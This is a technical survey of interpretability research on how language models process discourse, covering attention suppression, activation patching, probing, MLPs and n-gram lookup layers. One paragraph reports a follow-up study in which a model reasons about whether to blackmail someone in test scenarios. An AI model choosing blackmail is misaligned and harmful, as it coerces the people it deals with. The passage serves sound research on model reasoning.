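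An edge never moves information between positions, because it connects two components through the residual stream at a single position. An edge between two MLPs is therefore part of processing that either happens after attention has brought in information from other positions or doesn't need that information.

The position of the connective limits what the method can find. "So" and "but" are the last tokens of their prompts, so the causal mask makes every earlier hidden state the same in both runs. At those earlier positions $z_u^{\text{so}} - z_u^{\text{but}}$ is zero, and the heads and MLPs that process "Bob is hungry" and the two endings contribute nothing to the score there, however much the model depends on them. With a one-word connective, the circuit covers only how the last position uses the connective to choose between endings it reads from earlier in the prompt.

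Miao and Kan found separate circuits for antonyms, synonyms, negation, modal verbs and coreference, and looked for edges that appeared only in the discourse circuits. These edges ran mostly from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20, with none in the lowest layers. They take this as evidence that lower layers handle general linguistic features and higher layers handle discourse. However, the discourse prompts were multiple-choice, while the prompts for linguistic features were short phrases such as "The sky was bright, far from", with no list of endings. Some of the edges unique to the discourse circuits may therefore serve the multiple-choice format instead of discourse.

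Miao and Kan also tried a few sentence pairs without a connective, such as a young artist painting and an older man writing in his weather journal. They overwrote parts of each circuit with values from an unrelated sentence and measured how far the output shifted towards that sentence. Overwriting about 50 edges in the comparison circuits produced the full shift, while the equivalence circuit required about 100. The conjunction circuit had little effect. They conclude that the model tends to treat such pairs as contrasts. But the comparison edges may be more important for predicting text in general, which a test on pairs with a clearly different relation could check.

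### Silencing heads at the word "again"

Takmaz and colleagues chose heads by how their attention behaved instead of by their effect on the output. In the Dutch GPT-2, they silenced 25 of the 384 heads (about 7%), which changed the surprisal of "apple" only where the word had occurred before. They also tried silencing groups of 5, 10 and 100 heads.

They report no comparison with randomly chosen heads. Silencing any 25 heads might have changed the surprisal similarly, so the experiment can't show that a difference in entropy picks out heads that matter for coherence. The random heads would have to come from the same layers as the selected ones, most of which are in the later half of the model. Their tests on other stories make it less likely that the effect depends on the wording of the first set.

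The most useful comparison is between two versions of the story that mention the same two fruits in different roles. Megan eats an apple and declines a pear in the first, and eats a pear and declines an apple in the second. In GEITje, a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, the average surprisal of "an apple" after "again" was 4.7 bits in the first version and 8.5 bits in the second. It was 17.4 bits when the story didn't mention an apple. The model's predictions therefore depend on which fruit Megan ate, but more on whether the word has appeared at all. If silencing the chosen heads narrowed the gap between the first two versions, that would be good evidence that the heads help link "again" to the right event.

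Takmaz and colleagues also trained a linear probe to distinguish the four versions of each story using the hidden states in the last layer of the Dutch GPT-2. Its accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and they conclude that the model keeps track of the discourse quite well. But a probe could do as well using only the number of times the word "apple" occurs before "again". The word occurs twice in one version, once in two versions, and not at all in the fourth. This count identifies two of the versions, and choosing at random between the other two would give 75% accuracy overall.

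The 71.9% is also the best score on the test stories during training, so it is probably somewhat too high. A fifth of the 36 story sets is about 30 stories, so one story changes the score by about 3 points. Most errors confused a coherent version with the misleading one, as we would expect if the hidden states contained the words of the story but only weak information about who ate what.

### Blocking attention to a whole sentence

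*Thought Anchors* examines 20 reasoning traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard maths problems. The traces average 144 sentences.

The researchers first measured each sentence's importance without looking inside the model. They had the model regenerate the trace 100 times from just before the sentence and kept the runs in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning. They compared the later sentences and final answers in these runs with those from runs that kept the original sentence. This method, called resampling, takes a lot of compute, but the model only processes text that it has written itself.

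They then used attention suppression on the original text. For each sentence, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every head and layer, and measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities in each later sentence. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

In one of the problems, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first answers 20, because each of the five digits takes four bits. It then converts the number to decimal, gets 19, notes the discrepancy, and suggests that leading zeros don't count. Suppression revealed strong links from the sentence where the model decides to check its first answer to the sentence that gives 19, from the 19 to the question of why the answers differ, and from the early check to the explanation. An annotator might label some of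 these links as contrast or explanation, but suppression measures only their strength.

Suppressing attention to a sentence only partly isolates its direct effect on a later one. Blocking attention to the early check also changes the hidden states of all the sentences in between, and the final explanation can attend to those. Blocking attention to the check only from the explanation's tokens would measure the direct link alone.

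### What the modest correlations support

To see whether the internal measures were reliable, the researchers compared them with resampling. They calculated rank correlations for each trace and averaged them:

| Measures compared | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
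| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Attention from receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The agreement is unlikely to be chance, since the first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces and the second in 19. But a correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, and 0.34 means about 12%. These values support statements about averages, such as that sentences with a lot of attention from receiver heads tend to have more influence later on. They are too low to justify trusting individual links within a trace, including those in the hexadecimal example, based on suppression alone.

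*Thought Anchors* calls the correlations substantial given that resampling is noisy and measures something slightly different. Resampling captures a sentence's total effect, including indirect effects through later sentences. This would explain why the correlation is higher for nearby sentences, which leave less room for indirect effects. Correlating repeated runs of the resampling with each other would show how noisy it is, and so how high the other correlations could be. Distance may also raise the correlations. If both measures give higher values to neighbouring sentences, they will agree to some extent even if neither identifies the right links.

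The ablation of receiver heads had a better control. When the researchers removed heads from a layer, they also ran a version with the same number of other heads removed from that layer. The intact model solved 64.1% of the test problems. Removing 512 of its 1,920 heads reduced this to 27.7% when they were the heads with the most concentrated attention, and to 37.3% when they were mostly other heads. With 256 heads removed, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to tell apart. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than average, but the difference appears only when more than a quarter of the model's heads are removed, which also greatly reduces accuracy in the control.

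The attention a sentence receives from receiver heads also depends on its position in the trace. Late sentences share attention with more earlier text, while early sentences have to receive it over longer distances. The researchers mention this problem, but their only correction is to leave out the nearest sentences.

### Repeats and criticism

The researchers repeated parts of their study on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but not the suppression test. Receiver heads again attended most to planning and checking sentences, but they were no longer concentrated in the late layers. In the Qwen model, receiver heads had focused more sharply than in the corresponding base model, but Llama did not show this difference. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses receiver heads to pick out important sentences in a smaller Qwen model and also finds that many are about planning or reflect on the reasoning so far. Because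 it takes the method as given, it supports the description of what receiver heads attend to but does not test whether those sentences matter.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025), a follow-up that shares three authors with the original paper, makes the most relevant criticism. It studied scenarios in which a model may decide to blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences into the model's reasoning, for instance to express doubt, hardly changed how often it chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects. The handwritten sentences also had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. An artificial change can therefore make a step look less important than it is, because the model ignores or corrects text that doesn't fit.

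Macar and colleagues also found a weakness in resampling. After they removed a sentence, the model often expressed the same idea later. In the blackmail scenarios, all sentence types scored about equally on the basic measure, which *Thought Anchors* had used as its reference. When they counted only the attempts in which the idea never came back, sentences that made a plan stood out. So some of the weak agreement between suppression and resampling may come from this weakness in resampling.

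Repetition also affects suppression. The 20-bit figure appears in two sentences of the hexadecimal trace before the model starts its conversion. If we block attention to one of them, later tokens can still attend to the other, so suppressing each sentence separately will underestimate the importance of the figure.

### Pointers and the content they fetch

Prakash and colleagues tested a more detailed hypothesis than the other groups did. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds, and the model should answer "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it being filled.

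According to their account, the model first marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. They call these marks ordering IDs. It then uses a procedure they call a lookback, which has three parts:

- The **address** is a copy of some reference information, such as an ordering ID, at an earlier token.
- The **pointer** is another copy of the same information at a later token.
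- The **payload** is the content stored next to the address, which the later token needs.

The QK circuit matches the pointer with the address, and the OV circuit fetches the payload. Answering a question takes two lookbacks in a row, and a third comes in when the story states who can see whom:

| Lookback | Pointer | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Ordering IDs of the character and container in the question | Ordering ID of the drink |
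| Answer | Ordering ID of the drink | The drink itself, such as "coffee" |
| Visibility | A mark for who can see whom | Probably the ordering ID of the character who is seen |

The ordering ID of the drink is thus the content that the first lookback fetches and the pointer that the second one uses.

The best evidence for the answer lookback comes from activation patching at the last token. In one example, the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the question is about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee". In another story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from the run on the second story into the run on the original. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as one would expect if the hidden state already contained the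 word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story.

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions, and the second story doesn't contain the word. The result makes sense if the hidden state in those layers represents "the first drink", which is tea in one story and beer in the other. The model would then have to retrieve the word itself between layers 52 and 56. A patch that had only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce this answer so consistently.

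### When patching one place has no effect

Other experiments by Prakash and colleagues show how easily patching can miss information that a model uses. Swapping the ordering IDs at the character and container tokens had little effect on the answer. The pointer and the address both come from these tokens, so they changed together and still matched. When the researchers held the hidden states at the drink tokens fixed, so that the addresses could not change, the same swap in layers 20 to 34 made the model name the other drink.

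Sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which change how an earlier event bears on a question about Bob, gave a similar result. The researchers took hidden states from a story where the character could see the action and put them into one where he couldn't, to test whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both did. The researchers explain that the pointer and the address are in different places in these layers, so changing only one prevents a match.

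A discourse relation could be equally hard to find. If "but" added the same information about the relation to the representations of both spans, patching either span alone might not change the model's output, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither contained the relation.

The account has been tested mainly on simple stories built from templates. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly. The main results held for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and Qwen also used the same two lookbacks in stories with three characters who couldn't see each other. Prakash and colleagues could repeat only some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, where the information appeared in similar layers but different directions of the hidden state. They also could not determine exactly what the visibility lookback fetches.

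Later work on the same Qwen model suggests that some of these mechanisms are not specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) compares heads selected on stories with heads selected on computer code. The outputs of both sets correlated most strongly with whether a prompt involved a copy or an alias. In code, an alias is a second name for the same object, so it reflects any change to that object. A copy can become out of date, much like the belief of a character who misses an event.

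In the lookback account, attention from the question to "coffee" marks a real step in producing the answer. But attention alone doesn't reveal that the match behind it depends on order of mention, because the pattern would look the same if the head had matched the meaning of the words.

### What each intervention changes

The four studies cut or replace different things, and they check their results in different ways:

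| Study | What the intervention changes | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and Kan | What some components receive from others, using values from a second prompt | Random edges and a circuit from another task |
| Takmaz and colleagues | The value vectors of 25 heads, which become zero | The same heads on other stories |
| *Thought Anchors* | All attention to one sentence from later tokens | Agreement with resampling |
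| Prakash and colleagues | Hidden states at chosen tokens, using values from a second story | A specific answer predicted in advance |

Any of these changes can put the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text. The output may then change because the model is malfunctioning, which would tell us little about what the component normally does. The risk is probably greatest for attention suppression. In the hexadecimal trace, the sentence that notes a discrepancy stays in the text, but the model can no longer attend to one of the sentences that led to it. *Thought Anchors* acknowledges that the method relies on unusual inputs, which is why the method needs the comparison with resampling.

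Value zeroing doesn't redistribute attention as suppression does, but zero may be far from the heads' normal outputs. Replacing each head's output with its average output would reduce this problem.

Patching uses values from real runs but may combine them in ways that are not normal for the model. After a patch in layer 40, the last token in the story about Bob and Carla points to the first drink while the question is still about the second, and later heads can read both. The "beer" result is convincing because the researchers had predicted which answer this mixture would produce.

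The same design would work for connectives. One prompt could be "Bob is hungry so", with the endings "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", in that order. A second could be "Ann is tired but", with the endings "she keeps working" and "she goes to bed". The first ending is the right choice in both. A researcher could copy the last token's hidden state from Ann's prompt into Bob's, one layer at a time. If the hidden state contains the chosen words, the model should answer "she keeps working". If it contains only the chosen ending's position in the list, the answer should stay "he goes to the canteen". If it contains the contrast expressed by "but", the model should switch to "the canteen is closed".

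## What the residual stream and MLPs hold and compute

Even if that experiment found the contrast in the last token's hidden state, we wouldn't know which part of the model had put it there. Attention could have copied a finished result from an earlier position, or it could have brought in only the words, with an MLP then computing how they relate. Attention moves information between positions, the residual stream holds it, and MLPs do much of the computing. MLPs also add stored facts to the stream, and some recent models add vectors from a lookup table, so not everything in the stream arrives through attention.

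### How an MLP can combine two words

The prompts "Bob is hungry, so he", "Bob is hungry, but he", "Bob is full, so he" and "Bob is full, but he" all end in "he". Bob will probably eat in the first and last cases and not in the other two.

Suppose that in all four prompts, a head at "he" gives a weight of 0.4 to "hungry" or "full" and 0.4 to the connective. It adds two numbers to the residual stream: $h$, which is 1 for "hungry" and 0 for "full", and $b$, which is 1 for "but" and 0 for "so".

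No weighted sum of $h$ and $b$ can express whether Bob will eat. If the expectation that he won't eat were $c + \alpha h + \beta b$, its values for "hungry, but" and "full, so" would add up to $2c + \alpha + \beta$, and so would its values for the other two prompts. The totals should be 2 and 0. An MLP can solve the problem with two neurons:

$$n_1 = \max(0,\, h + b - 1), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\, 1 - h - b).$$

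| Prompt | $h$ | $b$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Bob will not eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hungry, so | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hungry, but | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| full, so | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| full, but | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both neurons write the same vector, the residual stream at "he" contains a prediction that Bob won't eat, and later layers can use it without attending to "hungry" or "but" again. The head's attention weights are the same in all four prompts, so a probe trained on them could do no better than chance.

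In a real model, an MLP at "but" might instead combine the two words before attention moves the result to "he". Attention heads can also do some of the combining, because softmax is non-linear.

### Facts in MLPs

The best-known evidence that MLPs add something of their own comes from factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching:

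1. Run the model normally and save its internal values.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again.
3. Repeat the noisy run with some of the saved values restored, and measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact at the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies it to the end.

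They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, and tested this by rewriting the weights of a single layer. The edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts, but ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. Writing a new fact into a layer also doesn't show that the model had stored the original fact there. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identifies.

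The broad division of labour between MLPs and attention has held up better than the idea of a single location. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites, an early one dominated by MLPs and a late one dominated by attention, in four models, some of which have no causal mask. However, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows that the exact layer can change with the wording of the prompt. Causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording.

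In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for a minimal set of layers that must process an entity before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the vectors at her name through a few chosen layers. The layers in between received vectors from a run about Bill Gates, so they could contribute nothing about Merkel. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough.

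On average, Llama-3.1-8B needed about five layers and Qwen3-8B about seven. A third of Llama's sets of layers and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. For about 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set also worked, but it is unclear whether the models use these backups in ordinary runs.

Hochman and colleagues then tested whether the chosen layers had to pass intermediate results to later tokens. In Llama, the layers had to do so for half of the prompts. For the other half, they only had to transform the entity's vector in place, and only the finished result had to reach later tokens. This is good evidence that a model can do several steps of computation between one transfer and the next. The test doesn't isolate the MLPs, because each chosen layer also includes its attention heads.

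Estimates of how much MLPs contribute can depend on the test. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention outputs recovered a lot of the answer's probability. But holding the most important attention layer at its noisy values reduced the effect of restoring a hidden state by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most important MLP layer. They suspect that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They put more trust in a test that switches off five neighbouring layers at once, in which early attention again mattered.

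### Averaging a trained model's attention patterns

Another way to separate the movement of information from computation is to use the same attention patterns for every text. The value vectors still depend on the text, so the heads keep moving information, but always from the same positions and in the same proportions.

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention pattern in BERT and two related encoders with its average over many texts, then trained a classifier on the resulting hidden states. Scores fell by an average of only 8% when every head was replaced, and hardly at all when half were.

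The table shows their results for the smaller RoBERTa model. In the last column, each token attends only to itself. The measures differ, but 1 is always the best score.

| Task | Ordinary patterns | Average patterns | No mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
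| Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The drop varies by task in a way that matters for discourse. Average patterns keep 92% of what mixing adds to the score for names (0.34 of 0.37), but only about 40% for the two tasks that compare sentences. The figure for sentences with the same meaning is rough because mixing adds only 0.05 there.

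Even that may overstate how well fixed patterns work. Hassid and colleagues started the second sentence at the same position in every input, so an average pattern could reliably connect the two sentences. In ordinary text, "but" can appear anywhere, and a fixed pattern can't adjust to its position.

### Training with random or fixed patterns

Some of the damage may come from the sudden change, since those encoders had learned with ordinary attention. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by training small decoder-only models with the restriction in place from the start. In one version, the query and key weights kept their random starting values, but the attention patterns still depended on the text because the hidden states did. In another, the attention patterns were random and fixed.

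| Task | Standard | Random query and key weights | Random fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value paired with a key in the prompt | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Follow a chain of induction steps | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Check whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Classify reviews as positive or negative | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

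Fixed attention patterns worked when the relevant digits were always in the same places, or when the answer could be predicted from the overall mix of words. They failed when the model had to find something by its content. The version with random query and key weights could still find things by content, and it formed an induction head. The rest of the model had learned to produce hidden states that made the random weights useful.

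Dong and colleagues also trained models to memorise about 262,000 random pairs. The standard model learned them all, the model with fixed attention patterns learned 67%, and a model whose MLPs were frozen at their random starting values learned only 19%. The frozen-MLP model had half as many trainable parameters, but it also stored only 1.13 bits per parameter, compared with 2.18 for the fixed-pattern model and 2.98 for the standard model. So MLPs did most of the memorising, though learned attention helped.

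On ordinary text, results depend heavily on the choice of test. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained decoder-only models with 500 million parameters, some of which took all their attention patterns from one fixed passage of text or from random vectors. The table gives the models' average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks and their accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

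| Attention patterns | Seven tasks | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.9% | 22.9% |
| Fixed, from one text | 50.0% | 1.4% |
| Fixed, from random vectors | 48.0% | 1.3% |
| No mixing between tokens | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed, from one text, in half the layers | 52.6% | 20.3% |

LAMBADA shows that choosing where to attend matters more than the first column alone suggests, since the right word usually depends on particular details earlier in the passage. Standard attention in half the layers was enough to recover most of the lost performance.

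Two of the seven tasks are close to discourse relations, but they provide little evidence. One asks whether a sentence follows from another. The standard model scored 53.1%, against 50% for guessing, so it had almost no ability that replacing its attention patterns could remove. The other asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. The model scored 63% with standard attention and 61% with patterns from a fixed text, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 5 points.

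### Fixing only some of the heads

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder with 124 million parameters. Halfway through training, they took the heads whose attention patterns varied least between texts, replaced those patterns with fixed averages, and continued training. Fixing 25% of the heads raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, by 0.8%. Fixing 50% raised it by 2.5%. When they fixed 25% only after training had ended, perplexity rose by 8.2%, so the rest of the model needs time to adapt.

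Removing the same half of the heads raised perplexity by 3.0%, not much more than fixing them did. Either these heads moved little useful information or other heads learned to make up for them. Models with fixed heads could still retrieve information. After training to look up values among 8 pairs, models with a quarter of their heads fixed were right 54% of the time with 64 pairs, compared with 26 to 29% for models with ordinary attention and models with heads removed.

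Heads with nearly constant attention patterns are a problem for a discourse probe because their weights depend mostly on position. The maximum weights that Eichin and colleagues collected from these heads would mainly reflect the length of the spans and the distance between them. The heads could still be moving information that matters to the discourse relation, because their value vectors change with the text.

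None of these experiments used labelled discourse relations, and results on them would probably depend on the material. In Miao and Kan's prompts, the connective always comes last, so a fixed attention pattern could easily locate it. An implicit relation in a newspaper article should be much harder to detect, because the relevant words might be anywhere in either span.

### Probing hidden states for discourse

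Hidden states may contain results that attention weights don't show. Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, trained small classifiers on the hidden states of seven models, one layer at a time. They used seven tasks, including choosing the next sentence, putting shuffled sentences back in order, predicting a missing connective, and naming the RST relation between two spans.

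Most models chose the right next sentence out of four at least 80% of the time, but even the best orderings had a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the original order. RoBERTa and the encoder half of BART did best overall. GPT-2, the only decoder-only model, was among the weaker ones. The best layers for each task were similar in English, Chinese, German and Spanish, but that comparison used only versions of BERT.

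Koto and colleagues' method may have put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. For most models, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence. In a decoder-only model, the first token's hidden state has no information about the rest of the sentence, so the average includes early states that are less informative than later ones.

Newer results for decoder-only models suggest that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token position it reads. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) describes linear probes that distinguish coherent stories from incoherent ones. The probes were about 80% accurate at the last token of the sentence that determines whether the story is coherent. Accuracy usually fell sharply at the last token of the whole story, especially in smaller models.

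The paper gives two possible reasons. The model may lose the information as it processes later tokens, or the information may stay at the earlier position, where later tokens can still fetch it through attention. One could test this by asking the model at the end whether the story made sense, with and without attention to the earlier sentence blocked. If blocking made its answers worse, the model had been fetching information from that sentence.

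Takmaz and colleagues examined hidden states at "again" and "apple" in the Dutch stories about "again". At "again", the hidden states barely differed across the four versions of a story. At "apple", the hidden state for the misleading version was closer to that of a coherent version than to that of the plainly incoherent one.

### Comparing attention weights with hidden states

Researchers do not appear to have compared probes on attention weights with probes on hidden states using the same discourse labels. The accuracies that Koto and colleagues and Eichin and colleagues report can't substitute for that comparison because they come from different models, label sets and texts.

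A fair comparison would train both probes on the same relations from the same model, with the same number of inputs and the same controls for connectives and span length. The controls matter more for hidden states, which contain a lot of information about the words themselves. A third probe trained on both kinds of input would show whether either kind adds information that the other lacks.

It would also help to probe the hidden state twice in each layer, once after the heads have added their outputs ($x_i^{\text{mid}}$) and once after the MLP ($x_i^l$). Any improvement in the probe's accuracy between the two would come from the MLP, since no information moves between positions in that step. The probe should be linear, because a more powerful one could perform the MLP's computation itself. In the example with Bob, a linear probe could classify at most three of the four prompts correctly before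 the MLP and all four after it.

A probe on attention weights might still recognise Bob's case from later layers. Heads there compute their queries and keys from the new hidden state, so they may attend differently once it holds the expectation that he won't eat. But the result can also stay in the residual stream without affecting attention until the unembedding matrix turns it into logits. The last layer's MLP runs after all the attention weights for that text have been computed, so its output can't affect them, though it can still change the next word. A probe that reads only attention weights must miss such results, however many heads it covers.

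The MLP still gets information from earlier positions only through attention. Attention can therefore be the only way for "hungry" and "but" to influence the prediction at "he", even when the attention weights contain no information about what the two words mean together.

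## Routes between positions that bypass attention

In a standard decoder-only transformer, attention is the only route between positions, but several large models from 2026 add others. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses attention in only one layer in four and recurrence in the rest. Like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it also looks up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens. In these models, an earlier token can affect a prediction even if no head attends to it. How much this matters for discourse depends mostly on how far back each route reaches.

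### How an n-gram lookup table works

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Engram, a layer from the AI company DeepSeek that stores vectors for n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring tokens. The researchers argue that transformers use several early layers to recognise fixed phrases such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", when a table could store them instead.

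At "he" in "Bob is hungry, but he", an Engram layer works as follows:

1. It treats tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple", as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the two-token and three-token sequences that end at the current position, here "but he" and ", but he".
3. Eight hash functions for each length turn the sequence into row numbers, each in a separate table.
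4. It fetches the 16 rows and joins them into one vector, $e_t$.
5. It multiplies the content of this vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1.
6. A short convolution mixes in the results from a few earlier positions, and the layer adds the total to the residual stream.

A hash function is fixed arithmetic on the token numbers, so unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. With eight functions, two sequences are unlikely to share all their rows. The gate and the gated content are

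$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(x_t)\cdot \text{norm}(e_t W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad u_t = \alpha_t\, e_t W_V,$$

where $x_t$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This looks like attention, with the hidden state as the query and the fetched vector as the source of the key and value. But there is only one candidate, so the layer needs no softmax and can reject the vector by setting the gate close to 0.

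With every attention link cut, a standard model has the same hidden state at "he" whether the previous word is "so" or "but". An Engram layer makes the states differ, because it looks up "so he" and "but he" in different rows of its table. The connective can then affect the prediction of the word after "he" without any head attending to it.

### Gains over a matched model

Cheng and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models on the same 262 billion tokens. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active at each token. One had 72 routed experts per layer. The other had 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for Engram tables.

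| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Facts about little-known subjects (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| Retrieving several facts from a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |
| Tracing variables through a long text | 77.0 | 87.2 |

The two long-text tests compared the finished baseline with an Engram model from slightly earlier in training, when its loss matched the baseline's. Before the tests, both models received the same further training on texts of 32,768 tokens.

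A table of three-token sequences helps the Engram model find facts thousands of tokens away. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because attention no longer has to handle local phrases, which leaves more of it for distant text. This is plausible, but their evidence consists of test scores and comparisons of hidden states, which don't show where the heads attend. The hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the baseline. This would fit equally well if the model finishes processing fixed phrases in earlier layers and has more layers left for everything else. Comparing how much attention the two models give to the nearest few tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

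The size of the retrieval gain is also uncertain. The Engram model's score rose from 89.5 to 97.0 over only 5,000 training steps, but every Engram version beat the baseline's 84.2. On the easiest test, with a single hidden fact, the baseline scored 100 and the matched Engram model scored 97.6.

### What the tables hold in released models

DeepSeek (2026) built Engram into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 196 billion parameters in the tables and 552 billion in the main network. This version adds four-token sequences and drops the convolution, whose benefit DeepSeek judged too small to justify the extra complexity. Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar layer in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 51 billion parameters in the tables and 125 billion in the main network. Qwen's layer uses sequences of two and three tokens and keeps the convolution.

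Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every row of these tables to zero and tested both models on questions of fact and general knowledge:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Change | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | -36.8 | 39.6 | -12.9 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | -14.4 | 75.4 | -9.7 |
| NQ-open | 32.7 | -9.3 | 32.9 | -5.2 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 89.5 | -8.1 | 88.8 | -4.5 |

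DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts. Adding tables raised the PopQA score by only 0.2 points in the matched comparison above, so the loss of 36.8 points doesn't mean that a model without tables would know that much less. A model with tables evidently stores facts in them that it would otherwise store elsewhere, probably in its MLPs or experts.

Reading comprehension depends much less on the tables than factual tests do. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in their own model, it kept 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests and 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. Reading comprehension is closer to discourse because the answer has to come from the passage.

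The gates are also higher at names. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", Chen and colleagues found a gate of 0.035 at "The" and gates of 0.20 to 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". They also used the gate and the length of the fetched row to estimate how much each lookup contributes. In one layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, very common rows served 32% of the two-token lookups but accounted for only 3.8% of the total contribution.

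Sequences such as "but he" are common, so their lookups may add little. But the gate depends on the context as well as the words. For "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times larger in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". Finding out how much of a connective's effect comes through the tables would require measurements at connectives.

### How far a lookup reaches

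A four-token sequence that ends at the current position covers three earlier tokens. Adding more Engram layers doesn't extend this range, because the row numbers come from the tokens themselves and not from hidden states. The second Engram layer in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash covers the same three tokens as the first.

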